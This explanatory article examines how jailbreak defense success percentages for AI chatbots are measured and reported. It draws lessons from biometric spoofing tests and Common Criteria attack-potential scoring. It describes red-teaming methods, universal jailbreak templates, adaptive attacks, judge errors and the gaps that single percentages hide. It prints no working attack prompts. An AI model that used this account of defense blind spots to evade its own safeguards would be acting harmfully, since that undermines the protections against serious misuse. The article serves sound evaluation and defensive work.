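# What jailbreak defense success rates should report: lessons from biometric spoofing standards

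## What a jailbreak defense percentage claims

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as for instructions to make a nerve agent or code to break into a company's network. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its developer built safeguards to withhold. People have found many jailbreaks, such as putting the request in a story or translating it. Researchers and hobbyists use them all the time, but the defenses exist to stop the few people who want to do serious harm, for example with a nerve agent.

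Developers and testers tend to express the strength of a defense as one percentage. Gray Swan, a testing company, posts results for new models on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and defines the percentage as the chance of a break within one attempt. In November 2026, the figure for chemical weapons requests was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. A developer announcing a new defense may instead report the share of attacks that failed, so 5% broken becomes "95% of attacks blocked".

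### The layers of a modern defense

Developers of the strongest models combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls this defense in depth and lists model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring among its parts.

The innermost layer is refusal training: the developer trains the model on harmful requests until it declines similar ones by itself. An input filter, often a smaller model used only for this task, screens the user's message, and an output filter screens the answer before the user sees it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that text for signs of a harmful task. Other monitors check the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it computes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test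 of seven models by the nonprofit FAR.AI, advises developers to combine filters with both kinds of monitoring, because each can catch attacks the others miss.

Account bans limit how many tries one person gets, rather than blocking individual prompts. A developer who sees repeated jailbreaks from one account can close it. Testers don't encounter this layer if the developer has agreed to leave their accounts open.

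Safeguards also differ widely in strength. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports an experiment in which fluently worded attacks succeeded 74% of the time on an undefended model. Adding a guard model, which screens text for harmful content, cut that rate to 3%. Five of the six other safeguards left the rate within the margin of error of the undefended figure. Readers of a percentage therefore need to know which safeguards the testers had running.

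### How testers arrive at 95%

Suppose a company puts new filters around its chatbot and announces that the defense "blocks 95%" of jailbreaks. To get that number, its testers needed a list of harmful goals, a set of attacks, a limit on the number of attempts, and a judge to decide which attempts succeeded. They then divided one count by another to get the percentage.

The company wrote down 100 harmful goals, each a request that the chatbot should refuse. It collected 20 published jailbreak templates that can hold any goal, and tried each template once on each goal. The attempt budget, the number of tries an attacker gets on each goal, was therefore 20, and the test produced 2,000 responses. A judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak, marked 100 of them as successes. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100 / 2,000 = 5%, which the company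 subtracted from 100% to get 95%.

Each of those steps involves choices that affect the result, starting with the choice of goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large published comparison of jailbreaks and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under "political activities", they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly no violation. A chatbot that answers harmless requests like these gets a worse score even though it has done nothing wrong. Timm and colleagues chose their goals more carefully. For half of their 360 goals, they had two outside experts rate each request, and they reworked those that a person could easily rephrase as an innocent question.

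The choice of judge can matter even more. The simplest kind searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every response without one as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares such a judge with two others on an attack that translates requests into less widely used languages. The success rate over 150 cases was 96.0% with the keyword judge, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a language model instructed to check how specific and convincing each answer was. The rates differed partly because many responses neither refused nor helped. On one of the three target models, 31 of 50 answers merely translated the request back into English. There is also no standard judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used ones, whose designers started from different definitions of success.

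Even careful judges make errors, and small errors matter when a defense's reported success rate is near 95%. Timm and colleagues use three automated scorers and count a response as a successful jailbreak only if it complies with the request, addresses the goal and contains enough of the harmful content on a checklist. They compared the verdicts with human labels on 600 attempts. The scorers wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. In the invented test, a judge with the same error rates would mark about 46 of the 2,000 responses as successful jailbreaks even if the defense had never failed, which is nearly half of the 100 that the company counted.

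Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation, here for one response per goal:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures the judge wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Both shares can differ between models. In one of their examples, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successful attacks on one system and undercounts them on the other.

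A language model serving as judge may also decline to score a response. This happened with 240 of the 8,003 responses in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, and counting them as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points per defense. The same paper distinguishes attack success from block rates, because a prompt that passes a filter may not elicit a harmful response from the model. "Blocks 95%" could mean that the filters stopped 95% of the prompts, or that 95% of the attempts produced nothing harmful, whether or not a filter stopped them.

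Then comes the division. The invented company divided by attempts. Testers can also divide by goals, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) defines both versions: an average over all attempts, and a rate that counts a goal as broken if any attempt on it succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues call the term "attack success rate" misleading, since the published rates reflect the share of goals that attackers reached and not the share of attacks that worked. The difference can be as large as it gets. Here are three ways in which the company's 100 successes might fall:

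| Where the 100 successes fall | Attempts blocked | Goals broken at least once | Goals the best template opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template works on every goal, the other 19 on none | 95% | 100 of 100 | 100 |
| All 20 templates work on the same five goals | 95% | 5 of 100 | 5 |
| Each template works on five goals that no other template opens | 95% | 100 of 100 | 5 |

A company can truthfully report a 95% success rate whether its defense keeps failing on five goals or one jailbreak template works on every goal. The company can probably find and close the first kind of gap, but the second leaves it with practically no defense against anyone who knows the template.

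### What the percentage leaves open

A universal jailbreak is a reusable template that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of a team at the UK AI Security Institute, compares it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information out of a model, as opposed to a single toxic reply. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls it a "reusable key" and sets the threshold at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, though other testers use different thresholds. Someone planning a weapon has many questions to ask, so whether one attack works on every request is perhaps the most important thing the 95% figure doesn't show.

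A reader also can't tell which attacks the testers ran. Timm and colleagues broke jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks and counted more than 100 million valid ways to combine them, of which they tested 1,500. Any attack set is a small sample of what is possible, and a set of 20 published templates makes a defense look stronger than it is, because developers patch the exact wording of attacks that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues therefore rewrote most of the public material they used.

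The number of tries also matters. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of succeeding per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent tries.

The same model can show very different attack success rates depending on the attacker's skill, and a single figure doesn't show this. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 attacks at random from their building blocks and had one experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, assemble 500 more from the same stock. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (about 6%) and 385 of the expert's (77%) were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 (about 2%) and 231 (about 46%).

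A defense percentage also leaves out how long an attack took, since a model counts as broken whether that took minutes or hours. Davies describes a team breaking two models released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes with a public attack that the team already knew, and the second took more than seven hours. Time also varies with the subject of the request. Breaking one model took something like five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful topics.

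The 95% figure also doesn't show whether the attackers knew which defense they faced. The company's templates are static attacks, fixed in advance and already in circulation before the filters existed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the method to beat a particular defense. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search against a live target because of their cost, but noted that these can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to plateau.

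A defense percentage also omits the false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that the defense wrongly blocks. Without that rate, the percentage means little, because a chatbot that refuses every request blocks 100% of jailbreaks.

### Biometric spoofing tests and Common Criteria

Testers in two older fields have long had to describe how well a product resists deliberate attacks, and in both fields they report more than a single percentage.

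A biometric system recognizes people by a fingerprint, face, iris or voice, and a spoofing test measures how often a fake, such as a gelatin finger, gets past it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies sign-in technology, publishes a widely applicable set of rules for these tests, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). The vendor submits its product to an independent, FIDO-accredited laboratory, which checks ordinary recognition first and then attacks the product with fourteen kinds of fake. To pass, the product must keep the share of fakes it accepts under a limit for each kind separately. FIDO then issues a certificate that states the level the product reached and the limit for that level. Vendors also report how often a system mistakes one person for another when people present their own finger or face, but FIDO warns that this figure gives no information about a dedicated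 attack.

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computing products. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, considers it particularly efficient for certifying chips and smartcards, which go into passports and bank cards. The developer typically pays for the process, according to the glossary of TrustCB, a certification body, but an accredited laboratory does the evaluation. A certification body issues the certificate based on the laboratory's results, and the 36 countries on the Common Criteria portal's membership list recognize it. A buyer learns from the certificate which security properties the evaluators confirmed for one product, and with how much assurance. That assurance depends partly on how capable an attacker the evaluators assumed. They grade that capability by time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment.

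### Four positions on what to report

There are four main positions on what developers should report about jailbreaks instead of a bare 95%. The first is to keep the success rate but have testers run a shared set of attacks on every model, as Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) does to test whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The second is to count only results from attackers who have studied the defense and adapted their attacks to it. The third is to report what it costs to break the defense, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts at $58 for the weakest model it covers. The fourth is to grade each jailbreak by its attack potential, meaning the effort and resources it demands. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a partial version of this that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira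 describes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

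## How biometric spoofing tests report their results

Matsumoto (2002), a security researcher at Yokohama National University, presented an experiment in fooling fingerprint readers with gelatin fingers. All 11 readers accepted the gelatin fingers at extremely high rates. Matsumoto argued that a security assessment should cover fraud as well as accuracy. According to *Gummy and Conductive Silicone Rubber Fingers* (2002), a short paper on the same work, testers had rarely disclosed how readers responded to artificial fingers.

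A press story on the mailing list Information Security News reported a success rate of 70% to 95% for fake fingers cast from an authorized user's own finger, which took less than an hour to make. LinuxSecurity's *This hacker's got the gummy touch* reported 80% for gelatin fingers that carried prints lifted from objects such as a drinking glass. The 80% is arguably more worrying, because a thief can get a victim's glass more easily than a mold of the victim's finger. The mailing list story also included the objection that the process was fairly elaborate and had worked in a lab. To judge that objection, readers would need to know what the attacker started with and how much work the fake took, as well as the acceptance rate.

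### Error rates for each kind of fake

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published a standard for these tests in 2017. The current edition is *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 30107-3. ISO uses the term "presentation attack" for any attempt to fool the sensor, whether with a fake or an altered body part.

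Laboratories group fakes into species, where each species consists of fakes made by the same production method but copied from different people's biometric characteristics. For example, fifteen gelatin fingers made from one recipe, each with a different person's print, belong to one species, and changing the recipe creates a new species. The counterpart in jailbreak testing is an attack family, a set of jailbreaks that share a method.

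Laboratories calculate each attack rate for one species at a time. These are the main measures, with their nearest counterparts in a jailbreak test:

| Measure | What it counts | Nearest jailbreak counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Share of one species' presentations that the spoof detector passes as genuine | Share of one attack family's prompts that get past the filters |
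| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Share of one species' presentations that the whole system accepts as the targeted person | Share of one attack family's attempts that produce harmful help |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Share of genuine presentations that the detector wrongly classifies as attacks | False refusal rate |
| Non-response rate | Share of presentations that cause no reaction at all | Share of attempts that return no answer |
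| APCER or IAPAR at a given attack potential | The rate of the most successful species within that attack potential | Success rate of the best attack family for a given level of effort |

A laboratory uses APCER when it tests only the spoof detector, and IAPAR when it tests the whole system. A gelatin finger can pass the detector as live skin, but the whole system can still reject it because its ridges are too blurred to match the owner's. Block rates and attack success rates differ in the same way in jailbreak tests.

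The non-response rate covers cases such as a fingerprint reader not registering a fake that isn't realistic enough. The attacker doesn't get in, but the spoof detector hasn't detected anything. ISO defines a separate non-response rate for genuine users, for whom a non-response is a failure.

A detector that rejects everyone has a perfect APCER of 0%, just as a chatbot that refuses every request blocks every jailbreak. The 2023 edition of the ISO standard added a measure for whole systems that combines security and convenience. It adds the IAPAR to the share of genuine users the system rejects at the same threshold, so a system that rejects everyone scores 100% instead of 0%.

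The last row of the table gives the error rate for a given attack potential, which measures a person's ability to attack a product based on their knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. Suppose a face scanner accepts 2% of printed photos, 6% of paper masks and 40% of silicone masks. Its error rate is 6% against people who can manage at most a paper mask and 40% against people who can commission a silicone one. Both rates are correct, but a buyer who sees only the 6% won't know that the scanner accepts 40% of silicone masks.

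### Why the worst species matters most

Testers of ordinary recognition, where people present their own finger or face, can recruit a representative group, and adding more people shouldn't change the error rate much. ISO explains that testers can't assemble a representative set of fakes. The age, thickness, moisture and temperature of a fake finger all affect the result, so a tester could easily define tens of thousands of species, or types of fake, from current materials. A proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still wouldn't apply to the next new material.

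An average across species (types of fake) depends on which ones the laboratory happened to make. Adding a few crude fakes that never work would improve any product's score.

ISO illustrates the problem with two systems and ten species of fake. System 1 detects 90% of the attacks and System 2 detects 85%. But System 1 catches every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, while System 2 catches 85% of each. System 1 is less secure, because an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get in every time. It would be better only if something else stopped attackers from using that species.

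The effect is larger in a test of the size that the FIDO Alliance requires, with 14 species and 150 attempts each. Say that one species always succeeds and the other 13 never do:

pooled rate = 150 successes / (14 × 150) attempts = 150 / 2,100 = 7.1%

worst-species rate = 150 / 150 = 100%

The company in the invented jailbreak test had this problem. One of its 20 templates worked on every goal and the other 19 worked on none, so its pooled success rate was 5%, but its worst-template rate would have been 100%.

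A companion standard, ISO's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), covers spoof detection in Common Criteria evaluations. Its third part, ISO/IEC 19989-3, tells evaluators to report error rates separately for each species and treats the highest as the main indicator of how well the product detects the tested species.

Even a rate for a single species depends partly on who ran the test. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, an APCER above zero proves only that the fake can succeed. A different tester might get a higher or lower rate, and practice with the material could raise it. ISO warns that the rates may not be comparable between similar tests or reproducible by another laboratory. It suggests that security testers assume the worst case, an attacker who always uses fakes of the best possible quality, and then rate how much effort and expertise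 it takes to make them.

### A FIDO test, step by step

The FIDO Alliance uses these measures to decide whether a product passes. Version 4.1 of its requirements, from January 2025, covers both the biometric part of a sign-in device, such as a fingerprint reader on a phone, and remote identity checks that compare a selfie with the photo on a document.

The laboratory first recruits and enrolls 15 people who represent the product's market in age and gender. It then selects 14 species. FIDO sorts species into Levels A, B and C, mainly by the time, skill and equipment they take, and requires six from Level A and eight from Level B. For a face scanner, a photo on a phone screen belongs to Level A and a paper mask to Level B. The laboratory must tailor four of the Level B species to the product's technology, so even this standardized test includes attacks aimed at the particular defense.

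Next the laboratory makes one fake per species for each person, or 210 in total. It checks that the fakes are good enough to use, for example by trying them on a different system that has no spoof detection. Without this step, a badly made fake would count in the product's favor. Jailbreak testers can check their attacks in the same way by running them on an undefended model first.

An operator then makes ten attempts with each fake. Each attempt should last no more than 30 seconds and can include several presentations if the product normally lets users try again. If the product accepts the fake at any point, the attempt counts as an error. If the sensor fails to capture anything, the attempt counts toward the total but not as an error. Finished products must limit repeated attempts, but FIDO advises laboratories to turn these limits off, so the test measures the detector without the help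 of a lockout.

Fifteen fakes with ten attempts each give 150 attempts per species. A product can make at most 10 errors on any species to meet the 7% limit, or 22 to meet the 15% limit.

Chance strongly affects the results of tests this size. If the attempts were independent, a product with a true acceptance rate of 5% for every species would pass the 7% limit in only about one test in seven, because it fails if more than 10 attempts succeed for any of the 14 species. With a true rate of 3%, it would pass about nine times in ten. For this reason, FIDO expects vendors to build in a margin. In practice, ten attempts with the same fake are not independent, so 150 attempts with 15 fakes provide less information than 150 attempts with 150 fakes.

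For remote face checks, FIDO also limits the pooled rate to 4%, so the product may accept at most 84 of the 2,100 attempts. A face scanner that accepted ten attempts from every species would stay within the 7% limit for each one, but would fail because it accepted 140 in total. The pooled rate is useful here as a second limit because it catches products that are slightly weak against every species.

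FIDO used to allow a higher rate for one species at each level. A January 2018 draft required a rate below 20% for five of the six Level A species and three of the four Level B species, but only below 50% for the rest. FIDO changed the limit to 7% in 2020 and added the 15% tier in 2021.

One weakness of the test is that vendors can prepare for its particular fakes, because the laboratory must give them its recipes and materials well in advance. Another is that a species can be defined very narrowly. FIDO counts printouts from different printer models as different species, so a laboratory could in principle fill most of Level A with near-copies of one attack. FIDO's biometric secretariat must ensure that species are roughly equivalent between laboratories. People who count jailbreak families will also have to decide whether two wordings of one trick are two families or one.

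The largest gap is Level C, which includes silicone masks, 3D-printed faces and videos from the more sophisticated deepfake tools. None of these are in the required set, so a buyer can't tell from a FIDO pass how the product handles them, however low the error rates on the other 14 species were.

### What the laboratory has to report

The report that FIDO requires is far more detailed than the certificate. The laboratory must include:

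- the IAPAR with its sample size, and the IAPAR of the most successful species
- the rates at which the product rejected genuine users, accepted the wrong person, or failed to enroll or capture someone
- the number and description of the fakes and species, and the number of people whose characteristics it copied
- the effort it took to make the fakes, and whether the laboratory could make them consistently
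- whether instructions for making them are public, and whether the laboratory customized them for particular systems
- each participant's experience with presentation attacks, and how much training the people presenting the fakes had
- what the evaluator knew about the product's spoof detection
- any feedback the product gave, such as "finger too wet", and what it does after a user fails every attempt

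Several of these items would have helped settle the argument over the gelatin fingers. A 5% acceptance rate indicates a more serious weakness if novices achieved it with a public recipe than if specialists spent a week on each fake. The feedback matters because an attacker can use it to adjust the next try.

The laboratory sends the report to the vendor and then to FIDO. It can't share the report with anyone else, but the vendor can. FIDO can also ask to see the laboratory's log of every interaction with the product. Most buyers therefore see only the certificate, but FIDO has read the details behind it.

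### Functional testing and penetration testing

FIDO's procedure measures error rates on a set of species chosen in advance. Common Criteria evaluators who follow ISO/IEC 19989-3 also do this, which they call functional testing, but they must carry out penetration testing as well.

Functional testing checks whether the detector works as specified. The developer and then the evaluator present fakes and count how many the product detects, using a statistical method. A certification body or a technical community may specify standard species of fake. If there are none, the developer prepares its own fakes and supplies them to the evaluator.

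In penetration testing, the evaluator searches for weaknesses that the functional tests missed. The evaluator has to create fakes outside the standard species, which can be variations on a standard recipe or new designs that target a suspected flaw in the sensor or software. The evaluator can use everything learned about the product during the rest of the evaluation, and keeps testing until the results justify the level of confidence the evaluation calls for.

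The useful result of a penetration test is a working fake and a record of how hard it was to find. The test doesn't give a statistical error rate, because the evaluator designs each variation in light of the earlier failures. If the evaluator tries 30 variations and the last one works, the product doesn't have a 1-in-30 error rate.

ISO keeps both functional and penetration testing because functional testing gives no information about species that nobody tested. Errors in a functional test show that a weakness exists, but a clean result can't prove that there are none. Penetration testing can find species that the functional test left out, but it depends heavily on the evaluator's skill and knowledge, so a failure to break in might mean that the product is strong or that the evaluator was not very good. Penetration testing also can't show how reliably the product stops common fakes, which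 functional testing measures.

Jailbreak testers already do both functional testing, which runs a fixed set of attacks on every model, and penetration testing, which is a red team's open-ended search for a jailbreak. Pooling their results gives a percentage with little meaning, because the red team can lower the measured attack success rate just by trying more ideas that fail.

### iBeta's levels and the ISO standard

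Vendors of face recognition software often advertise that they passed "Level 2" or "Level 3" testing under ISO/IEC 30107-3. Many of these results come from iBeta, a test laboratory with accreditation from a US government program. In iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*, a web page with results up to July 2026, the laboratory explains that it identified the levels itself in order to specify its test method more exactly. These are its current rules:

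| Level | Time to make and use the fakes | Tester's experience | Limit on material costs | Fakes the product may accept | Genuine users it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours per subject or species | None | $30 | 0% | 15% |
| 2 | 2–4 days per subject or species | At least one other spoofing test of the same kind of biometric | $300 | 1% | 15% |
| 3 | 7 days per species, 4 days per subject | At least ten such tests and 16 hours of research | No figure given | 5% | 10% |

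The permitted share of successful fakes rises with the level because the attacks get harder. A product that accepts 4% of the fakes at Level 3 passes, while one that accepts 1% at Level 1 fails. Someone comparing only the percentages would probably rank the two products in the wrong order.

The ISO standard doesn't contain these levels or their pass marks. iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), a brochure for vendors, confusingly states that the standard "establishes two main levels" of testing. It also explains that ISO sets no limit that would amount to certification, and that vendors may not claim ISO has certified or approved their products. The "levels of evaluation" in the standard's chapter of that name refer to how much of the product the laboratory tests: the spoof detector, the capture system or the full system.

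iBeta has also changed its rules over time. It originally set no cap on how many genuine users a product could reject, then capped the share at 20% and later at 15%. It introduced Level 3 in June 2025, for face recognition only. In Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article, the laboratory's staff describe custom-made, hyper-realistic masks and lighting arranged to suit each system's weaknesses. The first product to pass came from the identity company Yoti in January 2026, as Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness* reported. By mid-July, iBeta had listed two more.

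The public results are brief. iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2025) identifies the device, the software version, the demonstration app and the test dates, and describes the attacks as "mid-level methods". The version number matters because even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier spoofing results useless. Iris ID had passed Level 1 five months earlier with software version 2.4.2, and the Level 2 letter covers version 2.5.3.

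A letter may also reflect a second attempt, since vendors can retry once after failing during the testing phase, according to Biometric Update. iBeta posts letters only with the vendor's written consent, so a vendor can keep a bad result off the list.

Other laboratories use similar labels. BixeLab, which also runs Level 3 tests, warns in Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking* that people often compare or summarize results without accounting for the test conditions. Two products advertised as "Level 3" may have faced different attacks, so a buyer needs to know which laboratory tested each one.

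### Attacks that bypass the sensor

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the capture device, so it excludes injection attacks. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a stored image or a deepfake video into the system as if the camera had just recorded it. A face scanner could reject every fake in a FIDO test and still accept an injected video.

The FIDO Alliance excludes injection from its spoofing tests. For remote face checks, the vendor must document how it protects the product against injected and replayed data, and the laboratory checks that document without attacking the product. FIDO describes possible protections, such as projecting colors onto the face in a random order or asking the user to speak a phrase they haven't seen before, which make it difficult for an attacker to generate a matching video on the spot. FIDO may add penetration testing for injection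 attacks in a future version.

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, has started to fill this gap with CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification for detecting injected biometric data. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* reported in June 2026 that BixeLab had run injection tests in line with the specification, as well as its usual spoofing tests. The article describes spoofing tests as established and the injection methods as still emerging.

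## How Common Criteria grades an attacker

A silicone mask takes more time, money and skill to make than a printed photo. Common Criteria evaluators give an attack points for factors like these and add them up to get its attack potential, so an attack that takes more effort scores higher. They follow an annex to Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CEM, 2022).

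Common Criteria rates attackers and attacks on the same scale. The developer first chooses how capable an attacker the product should withstand. The evaluator then looks for attacks that work and estimates how much effort each one takes. If any of them is within that attacker's capability, the product fails.

Common Criteria treats motivation as part of attack potential but gives it no points. A highly motivated attacker will probably acquire more skill and better equipment, which do earn points. But the probability of an attack is hard to derive from motivation, and the value of what the product protects is subjective. Motivation mostly helps the developer decide which attackers to plan for.

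### The five factors

These are the points in the CEM:

| Factor | Points for each step |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
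| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none: the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers the whole attack: noticing a possible weakness, developing a method and carrying it out.

Expertise means general skill. A proficient person knows how products of this type behave, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and hardware and can devise new attacks. Evaluators assign the "multiple experts" level only when an attack needs experts in clearly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation.

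Knowledge of the product means information about its particular design. The developer shares restricted information under a non-disclosure agreement, keeps sensitive information within certain teams, and limits critical information to a few individuals.

The window of opportunity measures how much access the attacker needs. Access is easy if the attack requires less than a day with the product and fewer than ten copies of it, and difficult if it requires at least a month or at least 100 copies. If a system changes its key every week and the attack takes two weeks, there is no window and the attack can't succeed.

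Standard equipment is anything an attacker can readily get, such as software from the internet. Specialized equipment takes some effort to acquire, and the CEM's examples include power analysis tools and hundreds of linked PCs. Bespoke equipment is custom-made, very expensive or subject to controls on who can buy it.

An attacker can often substitute one factor for another, for example by hiring an expert to save time. The scores also depend on what other people have already done. Common Criteria notes that attackers with little expertise can use powerful tools if someone else builds them and distributes them for free.

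### From points to a pass or fail

The developer chooses one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 both assume an attacker with Basic potential. The other three assume Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High potential. After the evaluator has scored the attacks that worked, the one with the fewest points decides the result:

| Points for the easiest working attack | Attack potential it requires | Highest level the product can meet |
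|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

Suppose a developer aims for AVA_VAN.5 and the evaluator finds an attack worth 21 points. The product fails, even if it withstood every other attack, because an attacker with High attack potential could carry out this one. The product could still meet AVA_VAN.4.

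A certified product can therefore have a weakness that the evaluator knows about. For example, a product vulnerable to a 15-point attack can pass at AVA_VAN.3, because that level only requires resistance to attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential. Common Criteria calls such weaknesses residual vulnerabilities. Evaluators should also consider them together, since one weakness can make another easier to exploit.

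The levels also differ in how hard the evaluator searches for weaknesses. At AVA_VAN.1, the evaluator looks for known weaknesses in public sources. At AVA_VAN.2, the evaluator also draws on experience with similar products. At AVA_VAN.3, the evaluator also looks more closely at suspicious parts of the design and extends the public search to conference papers and university theses. At the top two levels, the evaluator examines all the design evidence systematically, following a plan made in advance. The search matters as much as the points because evaluators can only score attacks they find or think of.

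Common Criteria illustrates the method with a terminal that asks for a PIN of four to six different digits. In the worst case, the user chooses only four:

possible PINs = 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040

The terminal doesn't allow the 14 rising or falling sequences, such as 3456, which leaves 5,026 possible PINs. It locks for an hour after six wrong guesses but resets the count every five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without triggering the lock. On average, the attacker finds the PIN after 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours.

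The attacker can be a layman with standard equipment and no inside knowledge. The CEM gives the attack a total of 1 point, but its table assigns one point for an attack that takes more than a day and another for easy access, for a total of 2. The CEM also describes the result as below Basic, although Basic starts at 0 in its table. Neither slip changes the verdict, because the PIN check fails at every level, but a similar slip near the boundary between two levels could change the verdict in another case.

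### Identification and exploitation

The CEM gives each attack a single total, which doesn't show how much of the effort a second attacker could skip. Smartcard evaluators therefore score two phases. Identification is the work of creating an attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another copy of the product, using instructions from the first phase. According to ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), people who rely on smartcard certificates need to know how hard each phase is, because someone might publish the instructions online.

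The smartcard method has its own points, which replace those in the CEM:

| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0 / 0, under a day 1 / 3, under a week 2 / 4, under a month 3 / 6, over a month 5 / 8, over four months 6 / 10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0 / 0, proficient 2 / 2, expert 5 / 4, multiple experts 7 / 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 / 0 if public, 2 / 2 if restricted, 4 / 3 if sensitive, 6 / 5 if critical, 9 / not practical if critical+ |
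| Access to the product | Under 10 samples 0 / 0, under 30 samples 1 / 2, under 100 samples 2 / 4, over 100 samples 3 / 6 |
| Equipment | 0 / 0 if none, 1 / 2 if standard, 3 / 4 if specialized, 5 / 6 if bespoke, 7 / 8 for several bespoke types |
| Open samples | Public or not required 0, restricted 2, sensitive 5, critical 9 (identification only) |

Open samples are special copies that let the evaluator run test software or bypass some of the protections. They save time, but a real attacker may not be able to get one. The evaluator therefore scores the attack twice, first with the open sample, which adds points, and then as it would have to be done without one. The lower total is normally used.

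Evaluators add the points from both phases. The smartcard bands describe the attackers that the product resists, whereas the CEM's bands describe the potential that the attack requires:

| Total for both phases | The product resists attackers with |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating |
| 16–20 | Basic potential |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic potential |
| 25–30 | Moderate potential |
| 31 or more | High potential |

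Suppose an expert with specialized equipment takes three weeks to find out how to read a key from a chip. Identification scores 3 points for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment, or 11 in total. The expert uses only public information and a few samples, which add no points. If a proficient person with the same kind of equipment can repeat the attack in less than a day, exploitation adds 3 points for time, 2 for expertise and 4 for equipment. The total is 20, and the chip resists attackers with Basic potential. If a layman can instead follow the instructions in half an hour with standard equipment, exploitation adds only 2 points. The total is then 13 and the chip gets no rating, although the attack was just as hard to discover.

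ENISA assumes that the first attacker shares everything with later ones. It recognizes that this is the worst case, since rival criminal groups might keep a profitable attack to themselves. If the first attacker extracts a master key common to all the cards, exploitation gets no points, because the instructions passed to later attackers already contain the key.

Under another rule, the first evaluators to use a new type of attack that works on many products can count the time and expertise spent developing it toward its score. The certification body later sets a date after which nobody can count that work. The same attack then scores lower, so a product that passed earlier could fail a new evaluation.

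Evaluators can't spend as long as some attackers would. ENISA expects testing of a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months, so evaluators often estimate how long a complete attack would take. If they estimate a long time, they must base it on measurements or analysis, not on intuition or a lucky success. The developer can challenge the score before certification, and if the developer and evaluators can't agree, the certification body decides.

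The 2025 version was not yet legally binding when ENISA published it, but the European Commission had adopted an earlier version in January 2024.

### Attack potential for biometric fakes

Biometrics Evaluation and Testing (BEAT), a research project that the European Union funded from 2012, adapted attack potential to biometric systems. Tekampe, Merle and colleagues (2014) explain in *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks* that BEAT's researchers wanted an effort score as well as error rates because one "golden fake" can defeat a system that recognizes 99% of fakes.

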